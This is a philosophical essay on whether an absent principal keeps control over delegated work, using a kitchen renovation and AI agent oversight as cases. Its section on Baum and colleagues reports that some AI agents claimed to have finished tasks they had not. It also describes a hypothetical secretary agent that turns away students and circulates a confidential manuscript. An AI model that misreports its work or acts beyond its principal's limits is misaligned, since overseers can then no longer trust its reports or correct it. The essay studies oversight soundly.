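This rests on a view of control that Pettit develops in work on democracy. He prefers to define control as influence that imposes a direction or pattern on a process. Causal influence alone is not enough, since a woman who stands in the middle of a road junction waving her arms influences the traffic but causes only chaos, while a police officer who waves in much the same way gives it a pattern. Pettit does not require the person to deliberately steer the process as it goes along, and someone can have control while merely standing by. For example, a herdsman may let the cattle go where they like and ride in only if they stray, which Pettit calls virtual control.

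The herdsman needs a horse, and he needs to be able to see the herd. If the horse is lame, he can only watch the cattle wander off, and if he is asleep, he won't know when to ride after them. Pettit is explicit about the need for information. In the 2000 paper, which is about self-interest, he argues that people mostly act from custom and habit but begin to consult their own interests when "alarm bells" ring. The alarms have to signal that one may lose out in this sort of situation. For instance, the situation may be unfamiliar, one may have lost out in it before, or other people in the same position may be doing noticeably better.

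Alarms show that a principal can meet the epistemic condition without knowing every detail of the task. The herdsman doesn't have to know what each cow is doing. An owner whose builder has agreed to ring her if the cost goes a tenth over budget doesn't need daily photographs to keep track of the money. She can get on with her expedition because, if she hasn't had a call, she can infer that the cost is still within that limit. The silent owner hears nothing either, but she would hear nothing even if the house had burned down. She lacks any connection between what happens in the kitchen and what she is in a position to believe about it, which is much worse than not knowing the details.

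The posts help opponents of the intervention view more than its supporters, although Pettit has so far seemed to support it. Once in place, posts work without anyone watching or making decisions. If they keep the ball on its line, the person who set them up has surely imposed a direction on it. A bank instructed to pay the builder no more than an agreed sum works in much the same way. One can reply that posts protect only against the disturbances their maker thought of. For example, they protect against sideways pushes but don't help if the ball splits in half. But this is a reason to think that fixed arrangements give limited control, whereas the intervention argument is meant to show that they give none.

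Pettit moves partway towards the influence view in discussing an assembly of citizens drawn by lot. Pettit argues that the assembly is under popular control, since people set it up this way because they expected it to reflect what the population wants, and would otherwise have set it up differently. An opponent can object that the population has no further influence once the assembly is sitting, and so controls the arrangement but not the decisions. The same division came up with the political leader and the drones. Two people could agree on every fact about the assembly and still disagree about whether to call this popular control, which suggests that the dispute is partly about whether control of the arrangement or control of the decisions matters.

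Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, doubts that the causes Pettit describes are inactive until needed. In one of Pettit's examples, a golfer wonders whether to leave her club when the fees go up, and stays because membership is good for business. Pettit thinks self-interest starts to control her decision only at that point. Hindriks replies that people commonly compare fees before they join a golf club, so self-interest was probably in control all along.

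The power to intervene may also have this kind of everyday effect. A builder who knows that the owner might ring tonight has a reason to sweep up this afternoon, so her phone makes a difference even on days when she doesn't use it. Her power to intervene would then explain more than resilience. Breathing is different, because the prospect of a takeover has no effect on the brainstem. But suppose her phone breaks in the first week and neither of them finds out. The builder goes on sweeping, so she keeps the influence that came from her power to call, even though she has lost the power itself. The intervention view implies that she lost control when the phone broke, although nothing changed on the site. This is less strange than it sounds, because she could no longer stop the builder if he did something she objected to.

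### Seeing to it

Robert Goodin describes the same combination of knowledge and power in more ordinary terms. On his definition, which van de Poel and Sand use in their account of responsibility, a person sees to it that something happens only if they make sure that a process is in place, check on it from time to time, and alter or replace it if it is failing.

This is undemanding in one respect. As van de Poel and Sand point out, the process does not have to be her own action, so she has some choice about how to get the thing done. They also think that requiring her to be able to *ensure* the outcome is too strict, since she would then have to be able to bring it about under all possible external conditions. She can fulfill the responsibility and still not get the result. An owner who studies the photographs and replaces a builder who has stopped turning up has seen to the renovation, although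 she laid none of the tiles herself, and even if an earthquake destroys the house on the last day.

The silent owner can do the first of Goodin's three things before she leaves, and may do it very well, but she cannot do the other two. People would probably say that she "had the kitchen done" while she was away, and might hesitate to say that she "saw to it". This hesitation suggests that ordinary speech marks the difference central to the intervention view, but the evidence is slight, partly because Goodin was defining a kind of responsibility, and partly because "from time to time" does not specify an interval. Inspecting every six weeks might be conscientious for a house that takes three years to build, but a kitchen can be finished or ruined in six weeks.

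Goodin requires actual checking, while Frankfurt requires only readiness. The coasting driver can leave the brake alone for the whole journey and still be in control, but he has to watch the road, because being able to see it doesn't help unless he looks. Similarly, a principal can leave the power to intervene unused indefinitely but generally has to use the power to find out, unless an alarm will alert him. "Being able to find out in time" may therefore demand more activity of the principal than defenders of either view have in mind when they describe control as a capacity.

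Castelfranchi and Falcone used "control" for checking alone in their paper on delegation, but their later work on trust extends the word to cover both checking how the delegated work is going and intervening when it departs from what the principal wants. A principal who can do neither may still sensibly delegate, but she has to trust the delegate to be able and willing to do the work. The less she can check and correct, the more her decision depends on this trust. She always needs some trust, because if she hires a surveyor she must trust the surveyor. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, the silent owner has replaced control with trust. This may be a good exchange, since surveyors and satellite phones cost money.

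### The conditions of oversight, applied to the kitchen

Sterz and colleagues give the most detailed list of what a person needs for her checking and intervening to reduce risk. Some AI laws require this kind of oversight, but their four conditions apply just as well to supervising work on a building site.

Causal power and epistemic access correspond roughly to the physical and epistemic conditions, though epistemic access also includes knowing which effects of an intervention would be most desirable. A person has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Her intentions are fitting if they suit her role, which here means wanting to avert the risk and giving other relevant interests their due. These conditions are on the list because a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and she can perform that action, knows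 that it is called for, and wants to perform it.

Applied to the owner during her six weeks away, the conditions give these results.

| Variant | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions | Effective oversight by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contact | Yes | Yes, for what the photographs show | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photographs only | No | Partial: she sees the trouble but has no remedy | Yes | Yes | No |
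| Silence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries for self-control and intentions are the same throughout because the example assumes a sensible owner who wants a good kitchen. Real supervisors are less dependable. Sterz and colleagues mention people who are short of sleep or whose minds wander because the task is so dull. They also cite research on "learned carelessness", in which a system works well for so long that people reasonably turn to other things and may then stop watching altogether. After thirty days of tidy photographs, the owner may stop opening them, which would move her from full contact towards Phone only even though every line of communication still works.

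Timing can also undermine control in the first row. If the builder photographs a wall at nine, knocks it down at ten and doesn't play his messages until six, she has a picture of the wall and can give orders, but she can't save it. Meeting each condition separately isn't enough, because she must also know in time to intervene.

The table also simplifies the theory, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the context. A factory robot working beside a person may need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the recommendation and report the problem. By that standard, the owner's daily photographs might be more than enough for choosing paint but far too slow for gas pipes.

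### Supervision, luck and trust

Defenders of the influence view can accept the whole table as a list of what a good supervisor needs, but not of what an owner needs to be in control. An owner can delegate supervision, just as they can delegate tiling. If a surveyor visits every week with authority to halt the work, the renovation may have excellent oversight even though the owner fails the test in every variant except the first. According to this reply, supporters of the intervention view confuse being in control with doing the foreman's job, the same mistake that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio found in people's fear of robots.

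The reply has some force against anyone who uses Goodin's definition to define control, because Goodin requires the person to keep checking. It has much less force against Frankfurt, whose coasting driver is hardly supervising anything. The collapse objection is also that the owner could do nothing to make a difference if the work went wrong, not that she fails to supervise it. Di Nucci, too, distinguishes being in control from actively controlling by what the agent *could* do. A defender of the influence view who drops the appeal to this ability needs another way to draw the distinction.

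Defenders of the intervention view have a more direct reply. Suppose the silent owner comes home to exactly the kitchen she wanted. Either the builder might easily have made a mistake with nobody there to correct him, in which case she was lucky, or he could be relied on to correct his own mistakes, in which case she was right to trust him. Either way, they conclude, the kitchen was not under her control while she was away.

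The claim about luck is only sometimes true. Ninety in a hundred of the good builder's trips end well, so an owner who chose him for his record is not lucky in any ordinary sense when one does. If the way she succeeded shows that she lacked control, it must be because she relied on trust.

The intervention view is well supported by the case of a woman who tells a secret to her oldest friend. The friend has never betrayed a confidence, and will keep this one because the woman asked her to. The secret is probably as safe as it was before, yet the woman would naturally say that it is out of her hands. If she is cautious, that is why she hesitated to tell it. Her friend's reliability gives her grounds for confidence, but no say if the friend comes to believe, after much honest thought, that it would be kinder to tell. The example has both of the features that the previous section offered in support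 of premise 2, since the friend keeps the secret reliably and does so because the woman wants it kept. Anyone who shares the intuition that the secret is out of the woman's hands therefore has a reason to doubt that premise.

A defender of the influence view can answer that the owner also relies on trust when she is in full contact with the builder. When she rings to say that the window should go further left, she trusts him to move it. If relying on his goodwill excluded control, nobody would ever control work that another person does, and the intervention view would define something that never occurs. The difference must therefore lie in what she trusts him to do. With a phone and photographs, she trusts him to do what she says, so her own judgement in week three settles where the window goes, whereas in silence she trusts him to work out what she would have said, so his judgement settles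 it. On this version of the view, a principal is in control of a task as long as her present judgement can decide how it goes, and the delegate's judgement, however good, cannot replace hers.

This view is clear and explains why the owner who changes her mind about the breakfast bar seems to be in such a poor position. But it has difficulty accounting for a surveyor who stops the builder from tiling the wrong wall while the owner is out of reach. If this correction does nothing for the owner's control, then she has no more control of the work than if she had hired nobody to check it, and the head of a large company loses control of it whenever she has an operation under general anaesthetic. Some will accept this, perhaps adding that the loss is brief and harmless. If the correction does count, it counts because the surveyor acts for the owner and corrects what she would have corrected, not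 because of her own judgement in week three. But the builder who finds the rotten joist and departs from the plan as she would have wished is also acting for her and correcting the work. The surveyor is more independent, and people are bad at noticing their own mistakes, so there is good reason to expect more of the surveyor's checks. Still, this is a difference in how well each is likely to correct the work, and a sufficiently careful builder could make it very small.

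## The view that the delegate's responsiveness can replace the principal's presence

The cases of the surveyor and the careful builder suggest a position between the two views. Its supporters agree with the intervention view that a plan is not enough, because something has to notice when the work goes wrong and correct it. They also agree with the influence view that the principal need not do this herself. They think the owner can be in control from her tent if the builder responds to trouble as her reasons require, perhaps with a surveyor to check on him.

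### Tracking and tracing

The best-known version of this position grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Participants demanded "meaningful human control" because putting a person somewhere in the chain of decisions before an attack does not guarantee much, but they left the phrase rather vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) explains both and applies the theory to cars that can drive themselves part of the time.

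Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. Suppose the builder puts the sockets at waist height because the owner has a bad back. He tracks her reason if he would have put them lower for someone who could bend. If he puts everyone's sockets at waist height, he isn't tracking her reason, even though she gets the same kitchen.

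Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how a car can fail this condition. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software and how badly people concentrate when they have nothing to do, but gets drivers to accept all the responsibility in the terms and conditions. The driver knows that she is responsible but overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over from it, so neither party meets both requirements.

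Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or hold a switch while it runs. Whether a builder would have acted differently for a different reason doesn't depend on whether the owner is watching, and an engineer can understand a car while it is out on the road without her. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of how to put the theory into practice, applies tracking even where people affect the world only indirectly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) restates both conditions for systems that perform their tasks autonomously. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that control can come from people who neither drive nor supervise, such as designers and policymakers.

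According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the theory adapts Fischer and Ravizza's notion of guidance control. Frankfurt asks whether a person could intervene, but Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism that produces an action responds to reasons. They do this partly to explain how someone can be responsible for an action she could not have avoided. A theory built on their notion will naturally give less weight to the power to intervene.

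It does not follow that a responsive delegate is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), hold that systems are not under meaningful human control if no person understands and endorses what they do, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". A machine that built the owner's kitchen flawlessly, by methods nobody could understand, would fail their test.

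### Whose control it is

The theory can establish that the renovation is under human control without establishing that it is under the owner's control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind systems that involve many people, and that the two conditions need to hold only for some of them. The kitchen passes the tracing test easily because the builder understands his trade and knows he is responsible for the result. It would pass just as easily if the owner had died in the second week.

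The reasons the system tracks may not be hers either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want a car to respond to traffic norms and the intentions of road designers, as well as the plans of the person inside it. If a car keeps to the speed limit when its owner is late for a flight, it may be under better human control as a result, but she has less control over it than she would like. A client is in the same position when her builder refuses to knock down a load-bearing wall.

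Baum and colleagues discuss a more general form of this worry, from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. He argues that a system should track the considerations that really count for or against an action, whether or not they move the principal. But if those considerations are the same for everybody, tracking them cannot show whose reasons the system is tracking. Baum and colleagues reply that such reasons reach the delegate through the principal's roles. For example, a professor has reason to make time for her own students because she supervises them, and an assistant who acts on that reason is tracking something about her in particular.

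The reply does connect the delegate to a particular principal, but more firmly to her role than to her will. Suppose the owner is also a landlord, and so has reason to fit a smoke alarm that she would rather not pay for. A builder who fits it has tracked her reasons as a landlord and overridden her wishes. He may well have done the right thing, but it would be strange to say that she controlled him.

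### Near and distant reasons

A delegate may also respond very well to some of the principal's reasons and miss others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, while a broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly is a distal one. As Baum and colleagues retell the example, a self-driving car can slow down, merge and give way to pedestrians exactly when it should and still fail to follow the driver's wider plan. It might take an icy mountain road that she would never have chosen, even if it brakes perfectly at every bend.

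Suppose the owner is renovating to let the house from April. The builder finds damp, then old wiring, then a sloping floor, and each time he chooses the most durable repair. He could defend each choice to her, but the house is not ready until June.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio approach the distinction through traffic psychology, where John Michon divided driving into planning a journey, carrying out manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. They think it asks too little to say, as one reading of this division would, that people keep control of a car as long as it responds to them on any of the three levels. People would then count as being in control while "holding very loose reins", with their general plans carried out by processes that they do not really understand or control.

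That describes the silent owner fairly well. So although the theory of meaningful human control does not require real-time supervision, two of its supporters have reservations about influence that consists only of a general plan. They would want to know how many of her reasons the builder responds to, including the ones she never wrote down, and whether anyone who properly understands the work accepts responsibility for it.

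### Oversight arranged in advance

Baum and colleagues base a scheme for supervising AI agents on the tracking of distal reasons. Their example is a Secretary Agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so if she approved each one, she would be doing most of the job herself. Checking the totals occasionally would leave the agent free to work but be too coarse to protect what she cares about.

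The problems they have in mind develop gradually. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a respectable reason, such as a slot that has been taken or a topic that is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to someone with a good reason to see it. After it has done much the same half a dozen times, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow. Checking each action separately would not have revealed either problem, because no single action looks wrong.

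A human secretary would probably have picked up from working with her that students come first, and she could have asked him whether he saw why. Baum and colleagues think that nobody can rely on an AI agent to absorb such things, so the principal has to make them explicit beforehand. She does this in what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the delegation, and which of them takes priority when they conflict;
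- the boundaries of what the agent may do, including which data it may use and whom it may deal with;
- the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as the importance of supervising students;
- escalation triggers, which are conditions under which it must hand a matter back to a person, for example when it is uncertain, when the case is new, when the stakes are high or when its behaviour over time seems to be drifting.

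The agenda cannot be complete, and it only records what the principal would like. It has no effect unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it, whether training, limits built into the agent, or outside barriers and alarms.

The agent acts under the agenda, and the principal then inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Since constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of having the agent, they shift most of the effort to planning and teaching before the work and learning after it. Inspection can teach the principal about herself as well as about the agent. The researcher may discover how much she cares about her students only when she sees a week of refusals. She may also find cases in which the agenda didn't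 specify which of two considerations should take priority, and people the agent has treated badly may raise objections she hadn't thought of.

This suits work that repeats. If the researcher reads the record on Friday, she can apologise to the students and have a better agenda in place by Monday. The owner's builder installs her kitchen only once, so most of what she learns from inspecting it in week seven will come too late to help with that kitchen. Baum and colleagues allow for much shorter rounds, in which the agent flags an action for review before taking it, but these rounds require a principal who is within reach.

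The same is true of escalation. They present arrangement in advance as a complement to intervention, with triggers that determine when a person should step in. Their scheme therefore brings back much of what the intervention view demands. The researcher need not read every message, but she has to be there when the agent hands something back to her, and she has to read the record. Telling the builder to ring the owner if he finds asbestos does not help him when she can't be reached. She could tell him to stop work instead. That is a kind of intervention she can carry out in advance, though a bad one if he finds the asbestos with half the roof off.

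A trigger also works only if something detects that its condition has been met. None of the Secretary Agent's refusals was unusual, so a rule about unusual cases would never have applied. A running count of the students it turned away would have revealed the pattern, but only if someone had thought beforehand to track students. Baum and colleagues place such monitors outside the agent, along with other safeguards, so they do not rely on the delegate alone to detect problems.

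### How the arrangement fails

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the scheme can fail. In a specification failure, the researcher never puts her students into the agenda. In a translation failure, she does, but the system cannot put what she wrote into a form the agent can use, perhaps because it reduces a consideration to a crude rule. In a compliance failure, the system represents the agenda properly, but the agent does not follow it. In an inspection failure, nobody reads the record, or nobody could make sense of it. Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for a poor agenda and careless inspection, and the system's provider answerable for the technical failures.

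An absent principal can guard against some of these better than others. She can work on the agenda before she leaves, and perhaps test it on simulated cases, as Baum and colleagues suggest. But she cannot learn of a compliance failure during the work unless somebody checks what the agent is doing and tells her. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some AI agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. Someone who relies entirely on the delegate's reports would not notice. Baum and colleagues doubt that present systems meet the demands of their account, and conclude that where the risks are high and this kind of oversight is necessary, people should delay using such agents until the systems meet those demands.

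Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that their account gives only an illusion of control. A company can keep a well-written agenda, thorough logs and a history of revisions without anyone ever using them to change what the agent does. They reply that their account makes such "oversight theatre" easier to recognise. They distinguish an agenda that states reasons from a checklist, and reading the agent's behaviour for patterns from merely filing it away. The principal also remains answerable for harm, however good her paperwork is. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

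The reply is partly right, but it is stronger for the researcher than for the silent owner. Somebody has to look at the agenda and the records to tell a working arrangement from a sham. Being answerable is even weaker evidence of control, since a person may have to answer for things she did not control. Baum and colleagues say that delegating to such a busy agent over a long period is "precisely the renunciation" of control over the particular message that causes harm. The researcher keeps control over the standards by which the agent works, but this is worth having only as long as the agent follows them.

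### Whether the whole loop can sit in the delegate

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, offers a more general way to ask who has to do the sensing and correcting. It defines being in control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and derives four requirements from that definition. The person or group must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The loop must have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it will meet, a requirement that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. If parts of the system pursue their own goals, those goals must fit the overall goal well enough.

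Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that achieves it, though the two may overlap, and they put the control loop in the system. Someone who wants an office kept within two degrees of 20°C can set a thermostat and leave. If the heater is strong enough for a blizzard and the thermostat takes readings often enough, the system meets the requirements of capacity and a working loop. The person who set it does none of the sensing, deciding or intervening. This example is probably the clearest support for the middle position, because it shows that a control loop can be complete without including the person whose goal it serves.

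But the builder has his own aims, so he is more like the drivers in another of Chin and colleagues' examples. A delivery company sets routes and offers bonuses, but leaves the driving to its drivers. When bad weather closes a road, the company may have to reroute the goods or decide that they are no longer worth sending. It also has to notice whether the drivers can still do what it asks and whether their aims still fit its own. So the company runs a control loop around the drivers, in addition to the loop each driver runs from the cab. Chin and colleagues observe that the company usually has to trade capacity against alignment. Similarly, a builder with more discretion can cope with more surprises, but he also has more opportunities to follow his own preferences. If the owner forbids every departure from the plan, the builder can't choose tiles to his own taste, but he also can't change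 the plan when he finds a rotten joist.

A thermostat mounted above a radiator shows why the outer loop matters. It may hold its own reading at 20°C while people across the room are cold. It corrects every error it detects, but it can't detect that it is badly placed. Similarly, a builder who has misread the plan may carefully correct his apprentice's work until it matches the misreading. A surveyor with a second copy of the plan could catch this.

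So the delegate can do all the sensing and intervening when the task is simple and the principal had good reason to trust the delegate in those conditions. The more the delegate has to interpret what the principal wants, the more the arrangement needs an outside check. The argument so far doesn't require the principal to provide that check.

### Control extended into a tool

In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry reaches a similar conclusion from Shepherd's theory of control. Gentry thinks a person and a device can form a single control system, and gives three criteria for when they do. One example is a sports photographer who points his camera at a hundred-metre race while the autofocus adjusts the lens. Another is a driver named Caroline, who sets her cruise control to 65 miles per hour because the police patrol the road.

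The device must process information about the thing it controls, so it must receive feedback from that thing. The person must have a reasonable expectation of what the device will do. She must also delegate to the device, so that it takes over part of her intention. The photographer intends to take clear pictures, which involves focusing the lens, and he delegates the focusing to the camera by using it.

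The requirement of expectation bears on the epistemic condition. Gentry considers the objection that a person ought to *know* that the device will do its job. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, discussing a remote-controlled plane, says that a person must find out how moving the joystick affects the plane before she can control it. Gentry agrees that the person has to know how to make the plane roll, but not what happens inside it when it does. Nor does the person need to know that the manoeuvre will succeed, since on Shepherd's theory, approximate success counts as some control. A reasonable expectation is enough, and people can form one from past experience or from what others tell them. An owner who has employed the same builder five times has this expectation before she leaves and doesn't need photographs to keep it.

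Gentry also says how far the delegate may depart from its instructions. A satellite navigation device can change the route without any loss of control if the driver expects it to look for the fastest one. If she did not expect it to change her plan, she and the device no longer work as one system. If she did expect changes, but the device strays so far that she gets nothing like what she wanted, the outcome does not match her goal closely enough. By this test, the builder may replace the joist, since every sensible client expects changes of that kind, but he may not move the kitchen upstairs, even if he sincerely believes the client would like the view.

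The examples help the silent owner less than the criteria do. The photographer sees through the viewfinder whether the runners are in focus, and Caroline has a brake pedal under her foot. Gentry even says that the photographer deliberately brings about and ends the circumstances that join photographer and camera. As with the practised walker and the corridor lights, the person in the example keeps more ability to monitor or intervene than the theory explicitly requires. We would learn more from a photographer who leaves his camera in a forest for six weeks to photograph badgers. He may reasonably expect good pictures, and people would credit him with taking them. But if the camera slips in the first storm and focuses accurately on a fern for the next five weeks, he can claim at most to have controlled how he set it up.

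### Authority that someone still holds

The accounts discussed so far in this section explain control mainly by how well the delegate responds, whereas Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, starts from authority. On this proposal, an agent is delegated only while an operative mandate exists, meaning a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person authorised and can revoke. If nobody holds such a mandate, the agent is autonomous, so a person who gives an agent a goal but keeps no authority over its pursuit is no longer delegating.

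Dias Ferreira states that owning an agent or being able to shut it down is not enough to make it one's delegate. A software company may run an agent for a customer and be able to switch it off, while only the customer has the authority to direct it. Likewise, the electricity company can halt work on the kitchen, but this does not make the builder its delegate. A car that people call autonomous is a delegate on this account if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip.

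Any view that relies on responsiveness alone has a weakness, because someone can respond to a person's reasons without her controlling what he does. Imagine a neighbour who knows the owner well and, without asking, replants her garden just as she would have wanted. He responds to her reasons, near and distant, and would have planted something else if her tastes had been different. She may be delighted, but she did not control the replanting, because it was never up to her. The builder may respond no better than the neighbour, but he is carrying out a task that she gave him and could have refused to give.

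It is less clear what the proposal implies about silence. If "can revoke" means that the owner has the right to dismiss the builder, he remains her delegate throughout the six weeks, although she cannot exercise that right. If it means that she is able to dismiss him now, he stops being her delegate when her phone loses its signal and becomes her delegate again when she reaches the airport. That would be strange, since he is still working to her plan and spending her money. The right to revoke seems the better reading for delegation, but on that reading Dias Ferreira's test establishes only whom the builder works for, not whether the owner controls the work.

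Dias Ferreira also defines "agency loss", the amount by which a delegate falls short of its mandate, as V(best) − V(chosen). V is an action's value by the standards of the mandate, "best" is the most valuable action the mandate allows, and "chosen" is what the delegate did. The loss is never negative if the delegate stays within the mandate. V is judged on the best available information about the situation, so a delegate that acts sensibly on a false belief can still incur a loss. The delegate must also turn the mandate into its own intentions and priorities, and doing this badly is one source of loss. For example, someone who says "take care of my travel" probably has firm views about early flights that she has not mentioned.

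### When the principal changes her mind

The hardest case for the middle position is the owner who asked for a breakfast bar but decides in week three that she wants a pantry. Suppose the builder has tracked every reason she had when she left. He remembers that she wanted somewhere to eat with her son before school, and he moves the bar away from a draught she didn't know about. Then she hears about a boarding school from another traveller, decides to send her son there, and no longer needs the bar. She can't tell the builder, and nothing at the house would suggest to him that she has changed her mind.

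According to the test for tracking, he should behave differently if her reasons were different. Her reasons have changed since the morning she left, but he goes on building the bar, so he tracks only the reasons she had then. Skill and goodwill can't fix this, because he has no way of knowing that they have changed. Conant and Ashby, in a theorem that Chin and colleagues cite, held that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. A good delegate likewise needs a model of the principal, and that model becomes more out of date the longer the two don't communicate.

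Supporters of the position could reply that a good builder looks past his client's instructions to her distal reasons. This works for some changes of mind. If she would give up the breakfast bar on learning that it would block the back door, he can discover the problem himself and act on it. But it does not work when the new reason comes from her own life. A builder who guessed that his clients had probably changed their minds, and left out things they had asked for, would not be under anyone's control.

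They might also say that the owner's earlier decision still has authority. People sometimes bind themselves on purpose. She might tell the builder to ignore any second thoughts she has about the colour, because she knows she doubts her choices when she is tired. The advance control directives that Devitt proposes also fix instructions beforehand. When a principal has deliberately fixed her choice, a delegate who keeps to it against her later wishes may be doing what she wanted. But in the breakfast bar case, the owner didn't leave the builder a plan to stop herself from changing her mind.

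Chin and colleagues give the most useful answer, because they distinguish control of a particular goal from control in general. Control of a particular goal requires a system that reliably achieves it, and they accept that someone can keep this control after she no longer wants the goal. To be in control in general, she must also be able to set new goals and find systems that will achieve them. In week three the owner has a reliable system for getting a breakfast bar but none for getting a pantry. She also has a larger goal, a kitchen that suits her household, and the builder's success with the bar now works against it.

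Shepherd's measure gives different results depending on which goal we use. The good builder satisfied the owner on ninety trips out of a hundred without contact. Suppose that on ten of those ninety she changes her mind about something important while she is away, and he has no way to tell. Her rate is 0.90 measured against what she wanted when she left, but 0.80 measured against what she wants when she gets back. Dias Ferreira's measure of agency loss may not register the difference, because only an act of authorisation can amend a mandate. If her mandate specifies a breakfast bar and the builder makes it well, there is no loss by that measure. There probably would be a loss under a broader mandate for a kitchen that suits the household.

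The case therefore counts against the claim that responsiveness can *fully* replace the principal's presence, at least when she has not chosen to bind herself. The delegate may take over watching and correcting, but he still has to learn her reasons, and when they change he needs to hear it from her or from someone who knows. This requires less than the intervention argument does. In Phone only, the owner can ring and ask for a pantry, since she knows without a photograph that she has changed her mind, but she can't tell whether the builder finished the breakfast bar yesterday.

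## How much control is lost through ignorance

The builder cannot know that his client has changed her mind, and she cannot know how his work is going. In the intervention argument, knowledge is a condition of control, so her ignorance counts against her having it. But knowledge might only be something that usually improves control without being part of it. Donald Davidson's carbon copier is a well-known test case. A man writes on a pad with carbon paper between the sheets, pressing hard because he intends to make ten legible copies. He can't see the lower sheets and isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the tenth. Davidson thought that if the copies are coming through, the man is certainly making them intentionally.

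Davidson was writing about intention, but many philosophers accept that anyone who does something intentionally is in control of doing it. If they and Davidson are both right, the copier controls something without knowing whether it is happening. The silent owner would then need some other reason to think that her ignorance has made her lose control.

### Knowledge as part of control

According to Beddor and Pavese in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, a person is in control of doing something at a given time if and only if she knows at that time that she is doing it, and knows this through exercising her knowledge of how to do it. She need not be consciously thinking about what she is doing or how to do it.

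A clown who tumbles for an audience is using his knowledge of how to tumble, and that is how he knows he is tumbling. A clumsy man who trips may also realise on the way down that he is tumbling, but not through any skill. In another case, Fred is alone in the control room of a reactor that is about to explode. He types ten digits at random and happens to enter the shut-down code. He doesn't know the code, and entering it is not under his control.

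True belief isn't enough for control either, even with good evidence. The goddess Artemis aims at a papier-mâché model that looks exactly like a deer, and her arrow goes through it and hits a real deer behind it. She believes, correctly and reasonably, that she is shooting a deer. Beddor and Pavese say that she doesn't know it, and that this is why shooting the deer was not under her control.

They also consider a rival account, on which someone is in control if she can adjust what she is doing to keep it to plan. They reply that she could not adjust it without monitoring it successfully, and that, on a natural view, monitoring it successfully is knowing what she is doing. This reply helps defenders of premise 6 because it derives something like the epistemic condition from the power to change course. It does not answer someone who thinks the principal can leave the adjusting to the builder.

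Beddor and Pavese do not require a person to know that she is acting *intentionally*. Juan Piñeros Glasscock had argued against that stronger requirement with a case in which Sisyphus mops the floors of the underworld with water that gets dirtier by the hour. At noon he is cleaning the floors and by midnight he is making them dirtier, but he cannot tell when the change happens. Renovations can go wrong just as gradually, so even an owner with daily photographs may not know on which day the work stopped serving her.

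Beddor and Pavese offer two replies to the carbon copier example. One is to deny that he makes the ten copies intentionally, arguing that someone who isn't checking lacks the right sort of control. The other is to weaken the theory so that he need only know, through his know-how, that what he is doing is a possible means of making ten copies.

The weaker theory still excludes Fred, who has no idea how to shut down a reactor. But it may well include the silent owner. She knows that she has set a builder to work from a written plan, and that this is a possible means of getting a kitchen, because she knows how people get kitchens built. She still knows this in week three. So if Beddor and Pavese give the second reply, their theory no longer supports the epistemic condition.

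### Control without knowing that one is succeeding

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, agree with Davidson's conclusion but think critics can easily answer his example by attributing the copier's success to luck. Michael Thompson compares making the copies to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares the copier to an untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile.

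Shepherd and Carter therefore choose someone whose skill is not in doubt. In the 2003 baseball season, Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts (a batting average of .359), while the average major-league player managed about 26 per cent. His hits are the result of years of practice, and Shepherd and Carter think that he often gets them intentionally. Yet he doesn't know as he swings that he is getting a hit, because he fails nearly two times in three. They also give everyday examples, such as Beth, who tries to crack eggs without spilling any yolk and often fails.

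Their explanation is that someone who could easily have been wrong doesn't know, but someone who could easily have failed may still have acted intentionally if she succeeded through the control she exercised.

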